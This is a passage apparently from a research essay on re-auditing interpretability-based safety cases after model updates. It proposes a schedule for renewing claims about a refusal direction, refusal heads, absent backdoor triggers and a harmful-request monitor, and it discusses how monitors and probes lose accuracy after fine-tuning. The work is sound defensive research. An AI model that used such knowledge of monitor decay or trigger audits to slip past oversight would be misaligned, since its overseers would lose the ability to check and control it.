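A hypothetical developer's safety case for checkpoint A rests on the four claims about refusal, with the absence claim limited to a stated list of trigger types. The developer first rounds A's weights to 4 bits, then trains a medical LoRA adapter. Later it runs reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and finally it continues pretraining on legal text and repeats the post-training.

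The schedule uses three levels of testing. A spot-check repeats a small part of the old test to look for large changes. Re-measuring tests the old direction, heads or monitor again, with enough samples to renew the claim. A fresh audit searches the new checkpoint without assuming that the old components still matter.

| Update | Some direction controls refusal | $r$ and three heads control refusal | No trigger of the listed types | The monitor catches 95% |
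|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Spot-check | Spot-check | Re-measure | Spot-check |
| LoRA adapter | Re-measure | Re-measure | Fresh audit | Re-measure |
| Reinforcement learning | Re-measure | Fresh audit | Fresh audit | Re-measure |
| Continued pretraining | Re-measure | Fresh audit | Fresh audit | Fresh audit |

This schedule is a proposal. Only two of its 16 entries, those for the monitor after quantization and after LoRA, rest on tests of the same kind of tool and update. The other 14 are inferred from related experiments.

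**Quantization.** Duan found that frozen probes usually kept working after quantization, so a spot-check of the monitor is reasonable, but it should include the threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, 1,000 stored harmless prompts should produce about 10 alarms, give or take three, so 20 alarms would be a clear warning that the rate has risen. A spot-check may even be enough to renew the existence claim. The auditor draws 29 requests that the quantized model refuses, then removes $r$ and reruns them. If the model no longer refuses any of them, the auditor can again claim a success rate above 90%, because a direction that worked only 90% of the time would pass with probability $0.9^{29}$, or 4.7%.

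The lighter treatment of the other two claims is an inference from how quantization works. Simple rounding uses no training examples, so nothing in it would push refusal to other heads or teach the model a trigger. But it does change the weights, which could make a trigger work that was previously too weak. The auditor should therefore rerun the old tests for triggers, though a new search seems unnecessary.

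The monitor needs a full test after a LoRA adapter is added, because more than two fifths of Duan's probes lost substantial accuracy after LoRA training. The size of the test depends on the margin between the monitor's true catch rate and the rate the safety case requires. If the monitor catches 97% of harmful requests and the safety case requires 95%, the formula of He and colleagues gives a minimum of about 600 labelled harmful requests on average. The test should also include harmless medical questions, in case the update has repurposed $r$.

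To recheck the location claim, the auditor can start with the old heads, because the circuit for tracking boxes survived LoRA training on arithmetic. Applying that result to refusal is an inference. The auditor should disable the heads as well as test them alone, in case the adapter has created a second route to refusal. The absence claim needs a fresh audit because the new training data could contain a trigger. Comparing A and B directly is a good start, but the auditor should also search beyond medical prompts, because many decisions changed outside the declared scope in Usama and Qadir's experiments.

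Studies conflict on whether the leading heads stay the same after reinforcement learning. One found almost the same heads after GRPO, while another found only modestly more overlap than chance. The cautious choice is to search for the heads again. Testing the existence claim takes little work, so the auditor can try $r$ first and search for another direction only if $r$ fails.

Behavioural tests also give an incomplete warning here. When Usama and Qadir used reinforcement learning to train two stronger models on mathematics, the updates changed at most 2.0% of multiple-choice decisions outside mathematics. But they changed the substance of 9% to 12% of short written answers to unrelated factual questions, compared with about 5% from numerical noise. An auditor who checked only multiple-choice questions would have missed most of these changes. The case for re-measuring the monitor is inferred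 from one memory probe that lost accuracy during reinforcement learning on code. If neither repair nor retraining restores the monitor, the developer needs a different safeguard.

Continued pretraining justifies the most re-audit work. Individual heads changed roles during the pretraining of several models, often without affecting performance. When the developer repeats post-training, the model also learns to refuse again, and it may not use the original direction $r$. The developer should therefore build and validate a new monitor. The claim that a refusal direction exists probably still holds, though perhaps for a new direction, because Arditi and colleagues found one in all 13 chat models they tested.

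If a re-audit is unfinished at the planned release date, the developer can keep serving the previous version or remove the untested claim from the safety case and show that the remaining safeguards are sufficient. A full audit scheduled perhaps once a year would catch updates that nobody reported and errors in the original audit.

### The objection from cost

Frequent audits take time away from other safety work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* notes that a formal internal audit often lasts several weeks, and that each additional audit requires more interviews and documents from the teams under review. Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months on one round of review for one safety case. Repeating that every eight weeks would take about 26 person-months a year, which would occupy more than two people full-time for one model.

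The schedule avoids much of this work because most updates do not require a new review of the whole argument. Renewing an existence claim takes a few dozen to a few hundred queries, and developers can automate most of a monitor's test. They can also combine several small updates into one release and audit only the result. A record of which safety claims depend on which internal findings would let them skip retesting findings that no longer support a claim.

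Claims that something is absent from a model still take a lot of work to renew, because the auditor has to test every candidate again. A developer who cannot do this should narrow the claim or stop relying on it, rather than treat the old evidence as current. Safety cases should therefore be designed around claims that are easy to renew, with safeguards outside the model where no such claim is available.

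### The objection from continual training

A harder case is a model that never stops training. If its weights change every day, a three-week audit is out of date by the time it ends. Certifying each update does not solve the problem, because a 5% limit per daily update adds up to 100% after 20 days, which guarantees nothing. Much tighter limits are not achievable, because numerical noise alone changed 0.4% to 1.2% of decisions in the models that Usama and Qadir tested.

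One option is for the developer to train the model every day but release only occasional snapshots, each of which stays fixed while users have access to it. Auditors can then examine a fixed model, and operators can return to an earlier one. This gives up some of the benefit of continual learning, which may be acceptable for a high-risk system but not for a product that must adapt within hours.

A safety case can also rely on an audit of the training recipe instead of one checkpoint. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* treats a failure rate as a property of the recipe, which the auditor estimates by running the training repeatedly. If 59 independent runs produced no failures, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the resulting models fail the test. For the small fine-tuning recipes in that paper, a full audit takes minutes to hours of computing. Nobody could repeat the pretraining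 of a frontier model 59 times, and the auditor also needs access to the training data. The result would not cover later training data that users or attackers can influence.

If a model must keep changing while in use, the safety case can rely on internal evidence only within stated limits. The developer could automatically test the monitor and the existence claim every day, compare the current weights with the last fully audited checkpoint, and return to that checkpoint if either test fails. Claims about particular heads, or about the absence of triggers, would expire too quickly to support the case.
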